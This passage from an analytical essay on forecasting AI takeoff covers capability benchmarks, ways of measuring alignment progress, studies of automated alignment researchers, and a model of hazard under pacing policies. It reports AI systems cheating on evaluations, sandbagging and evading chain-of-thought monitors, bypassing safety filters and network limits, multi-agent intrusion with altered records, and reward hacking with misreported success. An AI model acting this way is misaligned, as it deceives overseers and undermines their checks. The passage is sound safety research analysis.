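On a graph, the index would be a straight line and the time horizon would curve upwards. The benchmark score would rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Someone who followed only the benchmark might report a breakthrough around the fourth model and a slowdown after the fifth, though the pace never changed. The horizon's curve steepens even at this steady pace, because the horizon doubles with each model. If progress were accelerating, the index would rise by larger steps or the horizon would more than double with each model.

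### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful only for models that are neither hopeless at it nor nearly perfect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind ECI to join many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that a model's score follows this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because neighbouring generations of models share some benchmarks, the method can compare models that never took the same test.

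The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. An ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Estimates are also least certain at the top of the scale. When almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, it is hard to tell how difficult the benchmark is, and the method probably overestimates its difficulty. An average over coding, mathematics, writing and general knowledge could also hide a narrow acceleration in AI research, which is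 a problem for forecasting takeoff.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take.
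2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and an agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

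The human times come from people who, like a new hire, have little background on the task. An employee who knew the code would often be faster. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

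Measured progress also depends on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 three months later, a factor of about 2.4. The 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes, a factor of 1.4. METR has found similar long-run trends at both success rates, so this difference may be noise, and a comparison of two models can establish little.

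### What the trends show from 2024 to 2026

In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose by about 14 to 16 points a year from 2024 to 2026, with no clear change of pace. The trend in time horizon is less settled. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and refitted the trend. The table gives the doubling time in days.

| Period fitted | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
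|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time ranges from about three months to more than six, depending on the period. METR gives no confidence interval for the shortest estimate, 89 days. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks cut it by a fifth in the fit since 2023, mainly because the estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

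The two measures agree better than this suggests. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). They estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, or roughly 13 to 16 ECI points. Their formula converts this rate to a time horizon that doubles about every four months, close to the 131 days that METR found for the period since 2023.

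The horizon data suggest that progress has been faster in recent years than over the whole period since 2019, but neither measure clearly shows that it kept accelerating through 2026. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but that estimate covers only one company, so it could be consistent with a steady trend among the best models from all companies.

A strong software acceleration should eventually make ECI rise faster, unless slower growth in compute offsets it. If each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, algorithms alone would add points at a rate of 12 a year during the first doubling on the accelerating path and about 21 a year during the third.

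### Measurement at the frontier

The tests are least reliable for the newest models, which matter most to a takeoff forecast. METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. In the January version of the tests, only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take humans eight hours or more had measured human times. Even Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At the pace since 2023, horizons would take more than a year to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

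Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. That method gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting the cheating runs as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but this removed much of the data from several long tasks, and R&D World reports that the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

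The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. Growth of that size would take 13 months at the fastest pace in the table above and about two and a half years at the slowest. None of the scoring rules is obviously right, because a model that cheats may have been unable to do the task honestly, or may have been able to but found a quicker way. Adding more long tasks would help with the 16-hour limit, but it would not settle how to score cheating.

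METR's tracker had no logged update after 8 May when Metavert read the data in October. A newer measurement of a different kind had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested how hard a task Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to the top of the test, so the paper could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

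### Choosing a threshold

Even a perfect capability curve would not give a date for a milestone without deciding what value on the scale counts as reaching it. Tadepalli doesn't need such a threshold because his returns depend only on growth rates, but forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive requires one.

The table below starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025 and extends METR's three trends to several possible thresholds. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

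| Threshold for the 50% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Early 2027 | Autumn 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| One working year | Start of 2028 | Start of 2029 | Summer 2030 |
| Ten working years | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2032 |

Raising the threshold from a month to ten years delays the milestone by one and a half to nearly four years, about as much as switching between the trends. If doublings get shorter over time, as some forecasters assume, the choice of threshold matters less.

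The Automated Coder has to replace a company's whole coding staff, who know the code and work together on vague goals, whereas METR's tasks have precise goals and need little background. Forecasters might set the time-horizon threshold anywhere from a month, if they think this difference is small, to many years, if they think it is large. They also have to judge how reliable the AI must be. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was ten times the 80% horizon, so a forecaster who required 80% success would expect AI to reach the same threshold more than a year later, if horizons kept growing at the pace since 2023.

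ECI has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring future progress in units such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they also ask what tasks a system two such jumps ahead could do, which can't be read off the scale. A company could learn more by recording which parts of its own research stop needing people as scores rise. But by the time those records showed a clear threshold for fully automating coding, the company would already be close to it.

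## How fast alignment research advances, and how anyone would know

Alignment scores are weaker evidence than capability scores, even when researchers design both kinds of test equally carefully. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem without having seen the answer, it must be able to solve that problem. Good behaviour in a safety test shows only how the model behaves in that test, because a misaligned model might behave the same way if it recognised the test and had something to gain from passing.

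Alignment progress also has no agreed unit. ECI points are arbitrary too, but the benchmark scores behind them mostly rise together, whereas measures of alignment can move in opposite directions. If a new model lies half as often as the old one but hides its lies twice as well, there is no accepted way to decide whether it is better aligned.

Progress on today's models may also fail to carry over to stronger ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that more capable systems have more ways to misbehave. Researchers can't safely test such a system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the more capable system.

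An alignment curve could track any of three things:

| What the curve tracks | What would count as progress | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of current models | Fewer lies and broken rules, in tests and in daily use | Models may behave better only because they recognise tests |
| Ability to detect misalignment | Auditors find more of the faults that colleagues have planted | Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones |
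| Methods that will hold for stronger models | Methods developed on one generation still work on the next | A later generation may differ much more |

Most published alignment results concern how models behave. A takeoff forecast depends more on whether researchers can detect misalignment and whether their methods will keep working, because the systems that matter most to the forecast don't exist yet.

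### Better behaviour, weaker monitoring

In 2026, OpenAI's models behaved better, but their misbehaviour became harder to detect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

But Astra was harder to monitor. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decrease in monitorability, the extent to which this text reveals misbehaviour, on OpenAI's standard tests. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. Forkast reports that a measure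 of how well models control their own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evasion results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade, so they are evidence of its ability to evade more than its tendency to do so.

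Weaker detection makes the improvement in behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose an older model misbehaves 125 times and monitors catch 80% of cases, which gives 100 flags. If a newer model also misbehaves 125 times but monitors catch only 40%, it gets 50 flags. Flags have halved although behaviour hasn't changed. These detection rates are made up. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so at least part of its improvement is probably real, but nobody can tell how much without a detection rate.

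An engineering decision can also make detection worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, in which the model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times. Such a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Companies rarely lose an efficient algorithm once they have it, but they can lose a way of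 checking their models as soon as they adopt a design that performs better without it.

Anthropic's results also suggest that a model can misbehave less often than some earlier models and still pose more risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports the company's best results yet on an automated audit of behaviour. In internal use, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service it wasn't authorised to use. Monitoring caught such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and all of them were aimed at finishing the user's task. Anthropic rated the alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models" released before Claude Mythos Preview.

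Mythos Preview shows why a better-behaved model can be riskier. *Section 4a*, a summary of its system card, quotes Anthropic as calling it both the company's best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. It misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did. Risk also depends on how much work AI does. A model that attempts to misbehave in 0.01% of its responses makes 100 attempts per million responses. If a company used AI for 100 times as much of its research, the rate would have to fall 100-fold to keep the number of attempts from rising.

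The ratings are too coarse to plot as a curve. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected an editing error in the summary of its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Readers had no number for how far apart the two ratings are. If a later model's rating rose by one step, they wouldn't know whether the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

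Some of the evidence behind the ratings is also open to dispute. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of that earlier card's reassuring conclusions rest on tests or comparisons that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt, though it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. Anthropic found that Opus 5, like some other recent models, often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic tried to limit this by using real code and real work sessions in its audits, and thinks it is unlikely to have undermined the overall conclusions.

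Tests of individual models can also miss problems that arise when many models work together. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a shared message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. A curve based on one model answering one user would not have shown this kind of fault.

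### What automated researchers achieved on weak-to-strong supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) describes the safety experiment mentioned earlier, in which Claude agents closed 97% of a gap and two researchers closed 23%. The experiment's task stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. A weak model, the teacher, labels examples, some of them wrongly, and researchers look for ways to train a stronger model, the student, to do better than its teacher.

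The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the best score is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 means the student gets about 65% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets just over 79%.

The two human researchers only tuned four existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones, so the scores compare these two approaches as well as human and AI researchers. The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared their results and code. Their work took five days and cost about $18,000.

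The agents developed their methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the methods did not always work on other tasks. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, but a second worked on mathematics but not on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, it added half a point, which was within noise. They suspect they had not found the best way to apply it, and they also think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

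The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They used accidental patterns in the data, kept lucky runs and worked out some hidden answers from the scoring system's responses. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. The results on mathematics and coding are more convincing than a high score on the original test, which partly reflects practice on that test because the agents could submit as many answers as they liked.

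Even a perfect score would not show that people can supervise superhuman AI. Wen and colleagues could use correct labels to check whether the student had improved, but people supervising a much smarter system might have nothing to check it against.

People also helped the nine agents by starting each one on a different broad research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) thinks that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people still played, so he considers the main question to be when AI systems will be able to propose good ones themselves.

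### Fixing ten known faults

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) partly answered him with a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with each attempt limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

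Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. They calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark and combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 33%, rather than the ordinary average of 47%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behaviour, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

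For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced the faults in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds longer conversations with a model to provoke misbehaviour. It was important to use several benchmarks, because methods the agents developed on only one did not carry over.

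For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favored the agents. They could learn from every attempt, while the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas for each fault. Even if all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 noisy scores would usually be higher than the best of four. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

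A separate comparison gives better evidence on whether people need to choose the research direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. This fits the April study, where broad directions helped but detailed ideas prepared in advance made results worse. The agents showed some skill at choosing methods, but people still chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, so the comparison didn't test whether agents can decide which problems matter.

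Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which an AI system helps align a slightly stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, close to the released model's 72%. But the test covered only those ten faults, and Opus 4.8 was just two ECI points ahead of Sonnet 5, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

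Fast feedback made these results possible, and Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to take longer. Some may appear only when an agent works for days, and only in a few runs. The five agents made about 30 scored attempts each. If each attempt needed a three-day test, an agent running the tests one after another would take about 90 days. On the accelerating path described at the start, the third doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than that. Extra agents would not make each test finish sooner. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which experiments will work, so that the slow tests go to the best ideas.

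The agents cheated here too, and monitoring caught it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had retested the same method to get a higher score by luck, but some had tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. None of the detected cheating produced a reported result. The true rate could be higher, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

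### Whether AI can do the parts that matter most

Both sides of the dispute over automating alignment research accept that AI can make progress on problems with a clear score. They disagree about how much that progress can help make much stronger systems safe.

Wen and colleagues argue for automating alignment research. One of them, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has long proposed using AI for this work. The group says safety research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents take over the measurable problems, people can spend their time on the vague and risky ones. The agents' ideas have so far taken much less time to understand and check than people would have needed to come up with them. A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would also help researchers train AI for work that nobody can score. In the group's view, the main job left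 to people is designing good tests.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, think the hard part is deciding what a test shows. They borrow Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but even experts make systematic mistakes on others. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research depends on many tasks of this second kind. Capability research has fewer of them, because a developer can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again.

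Combining evidence is one of the tasks they worry about. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. An aligned model always passes the team's tests, while a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a schemer could recognise all ten tests and pass every one. The same ten passes then reduce the probability only to about 9%, and ten more tests with the same weakness would hardly reduce it further.

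Human researchers make this kind of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, although they had no evidence for it. Later experiments corrected that error, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error might be a dangerous system that a company has already deployed.

They expect AI to make such errors harder to find. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more work than anyone can review. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as using a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Current systems already misreport their work. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat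 the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Developers can catch most mistakes like these today because the tasks are easy to check.

Supporters of automation reply that developers could train AI on research tasks that people can check and rely on the skill to carry over to the rest. Developers could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim while a person judges the point on which it depends. Bowkis and colleagues consider these the leading options but find gaps in both. Nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without some way to check the harder work. Existing methods for breaking up a judgement also lack a good way to combine uncertain, related pieces of evidence.

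Much of this argument applies even if no automated researcher deliberately tampers with its results or its successor. Chen and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could help guard against tampering by developing better ways to monitor AI, including monitoring each other. The Astra results make that defence look less secure, at least where it depends on reading a model's reasoning.

The studies so far support the optimists on well-understood faults but don't test the disputed part. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Bowkis and colleagues, and they chose problems for which benchmarks could replace human judgement. The evidence makes it plausible that AI will soon fix many known faults cheaply, but it gives much less reason to expect that AI can show a new kind of system to be safe.

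A plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next has to work many times in a row. If each handover has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60%. This assumes the outcomes are independent, but a hidden fault in one generation could make later failures more likely.

### Measuring what researchers miss

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could test this directly, in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI help. The detection curve could then be measured as the share of planted errors that reviewers find.

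Planting errors would also help estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and 30 real ones, there are probably about 50 real errors, 20 of them still undetected. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there are about 100 real errors and 70 remain. Repeating the exercise with each new model would at least show whether detection was improving.

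Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents reach the right conclusions from the records of finished research projects whose results they have not seen. Another option is to have non-specialists supervise agents on problems that only specialists can check, and then have specialists grade the outcome. This would reproduce some of the difficulty of supervising a smarter system while keeping a reliable answer to compare with.

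Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether alignment methods will last by using information about earlier generations of models to predict the faults of each new one. If researchers could predict which faults would appear and which fixes would stop working, they would have better grounds for trusting their methods on the next model. Even after a long run of success, though, the predictions could fail for a system that differed greatly from earlier ones.

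### Why errors in the two curves go together

A forecaster who underestimates how much AI helps research will probably underestimate both capability and alignment progress, because the same AI agents can write code, run experiments and search for better methods in either field. But some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, so a general speed-up can still leave developers less prepared.

In the made-up example below, a dangerous system would arrive in 36 months without AI help. Preparing for it takes 12 months of research that AI can speed up, followed by six months of testing that AI can't speed up. AI speeds up capability research and safety research equally.

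| Speed-up from AI | Months until the system arrives | Months needed for safety work | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 2-fold | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 4-fold | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 6-fold | 6 | 8 | −2 |

Someone who expected a twofold speed-up and got a sixfold one would have underestimated progress in both fields, yet the safety work would be two months late instead of six months early. Training time and slow experiments would also delay capability research, leaving more time than the table shows. The result depends on which field has more work that AI can't speed up, and Bowkis and colleagues' argument suggests that alignment has more.

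The errors can also go in opposite directions. In the narrow acceleration described earlier, AI would help capability research more than alignment research, because more capability results are easy to score. A forecaster who assumed equal help would then underestimate capability progress and overestimate alignment progress.

Faster progress could also widen the gap between each model and the model that helps check it. If a new generation takes three months to train, the gap is about four ECI points at the recent pace of progress and about 11 at three times that pace. The gap in the test with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was two points.

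## Modelling capability and safety research together

Danger can build up gradually as AI systems improve, while each month of safety research removes some of it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both processes together for an AI company advancing from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. He asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger of losing control of AI and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay matters because a rival country could otherwise take the lead.

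### From compute to capability and safety knowledge

The company's compute, K, doubles every six months, whatever the company does with it. A share i serves customers, a share x goes to capability research and a share s goes to safety research. Two equations describe what the research achieves:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

dS/dt = a × 0.086 × y(s)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of capability research. Research also speeds up as F rises, because the company's own AI does the work. The factor φ(F) represents this speedup and is ten times as high at F = 1 as at F = 0.

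At full speed, the company spends half of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which by itself makes research 2.8 times faster. Better AI raises the total speedup to 28 times by the end. Capability takes 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three months to cover the second.

These equations have no separate term for ideas getting harder to find. Gan chooses the speed of research so that takeoff lasts 18 months. That one number therefore hides all the uncertainty about r, experimental compute and training time.

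S is safety knowledge, and a is the productivity of safety research, with 1 as the value Gan uses for his main scenario. The function y(s) gives the effect of the share of compute spent on safety:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

When the company uses its usual 5% of compute for safety, y is 1. If it moves all of its compute to safety, that share rises 20-fold but y rises only to 2.74. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from watching systems the company has already released.

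### The danger of having a system and of building the next one

The hazard is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet. Gan writes it as:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of using a system of a given capability, which builds up for as long as the system runs. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the company adds, however long that takes. The distinction comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

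Suppose a system in use adds 0.01 to the total hazard each month, and moving to the next system adds 0.06. A company that moves on after three months has accumulated a hazard of 0.09. If it waits twelve months, the total doubles to 0.18. Waiting is safer only if safety research during the extra months lowers the hazards enough to offset this increase.

The factor e^(−S) represents that research. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard, for the current system and for every later one. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard summed over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and about an 11% probability of catastrophe.

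### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes most of his key inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Probability with good outside risk assessment and a cap on risk | 40% | AI Futures Project |
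| Delay before a rival catches up | About 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Division of hazard at full speed | Half state, half step | Gan |
| Effect of 20 times as much safety compute | 2.74 times the learning | Gan |

The AI Futures Project offers the first three numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan mentions one group of forecasters who put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%.

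Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so Gan infers it from the gap between 75% and 40%. He treats the safer regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with the usual 5% of compute on safety and no growth in compute. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and 40% to 0.51. To lower the hazard from 1.39 to 0.51 in a year, safety research has to remove about 8.3% of all later hazard each month, which gives the 0.086 in the equation.

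The model's main input is the difference between two guesses, as Gan reinterpreted them. If the second guess had been 60%, refitting the model would cut its estimate of safety research productivity by more than half.

### Whether one company can keep both promises

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.049 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, people would lose control after 11 days on average.

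The company therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all of its compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months in all, 18 for takeoff at full speed plus 12 of allowed delay. The general formula for the minimum time is:

T ≥ ln(57) / (a × 0.086 × 2.74) = 17.2/a months

If safety research is half as productive, a is 0.5 and the minimum rises to about 34 months. The company then can't keep both promises, even if it spends no compute on capability. It might keep them only if productivity is at least 0.57.

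By this arithmetic, safety research at half the fitted productivity would require a delay of at least 16 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, while an international agreement could allow a delay of years or even decades. Its scenario *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation, depicts such an agreement.

Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee success, because the company also has to build the final system. Gan suggests that the company first put all of its compute into safety research for 12 months, leaving capability at the level of the Automated Coder. Compute quadruples in that year, so the company can then follow the full-speed path using 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. It spends the other 87.5% on safety until takeoff ends in month 30.

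This plan meets both commitments if productivity is at least 0.69. Nobody knows whether another plan would meet them if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69. The table compares the probability of catastrophe under the plan with the probability at full speed. The 88% and 22% figures are new calculations from Gan's equations.

| Productivity of safety research | Full speed | Learn first | Does learning first keep both promises? |
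|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 2% | Yes |
| 0.69 | 88% | 8% | Only just |
| 0.5 | 94% | 22% | No, it breaks the ceiling |

Gan's summary compares a risk of 8% with one of 75% at full speed, but these figures assume different productivities. At equal productivity, the comparison is 8% with 88%, or 2% with 75%. The last row also shows that a plan can be worth following even if it fails to keep the hazard below its ceiling. At half productivity, the hazard ends at almost four times the ceiling, but the total risk is less than a quarter of the risk at full speed.

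Under this plan, customers get no service from the company for two and a half years. Gan values the loss at 13% of the services they would have received over five years. If the government could rule out productivity below 1, a version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce the loss to 4.1% and leave a risk of 8%.

### How the pacing options compare

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for a government to slow development:

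- a temporary pause, for example by making companies use all of their compute to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a ban on using models less than about nine months old for AI research
- a cap on each company's risk, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk

Under the second option, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would gain little by hiding capability research in its safety budget, since its competitors would get the results too.

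Gan adds a version of the pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, and adjusts each option to use at most a year of delay. The table gives the probability of catastrophe. In the last column, he rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk.

| Option | Safety research works as fitted | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares | 16% | 80% |
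| Pause, freed compute to safety | 20% | 70% |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 71% |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 92% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 64.5% | The company can't finish |

The monthly hazard ceiling works badly if a company slows down only when it reaches the limit, because the hazard then stays just below the ceiling for months and the risk accumulates. Such a company could stay below the ceiling for 30 months and still have a 77% chance of catastrophe. A company that learns first satisfies the same ceiling with a 2% risk, so a limit on cumulative hazard would be a better target than a limit on each month's hazard.

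If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares and older models make things worse because the company spends longer with dangerous systems. The two pauses still help, because compute keeps growing while the company waits, so it then passes through the most dangerous levels of capability more quickly. This assumes that a faster step is no more dangerous than a slow one. The AI Futures Project fears that faster is more dangerous, at least for international agreements, since unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed.

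The timing of a pause matters too. When safety research does work, and the company afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, Gan gives the value of one extra month as:

v = mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come and w is the hazard of keeping the current system for another month. At the start of takeoff, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. After month 15.9, v falls below zero, when the current system is already dangerous and less of the hazard is still to come.

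### Which results depend on the judgments

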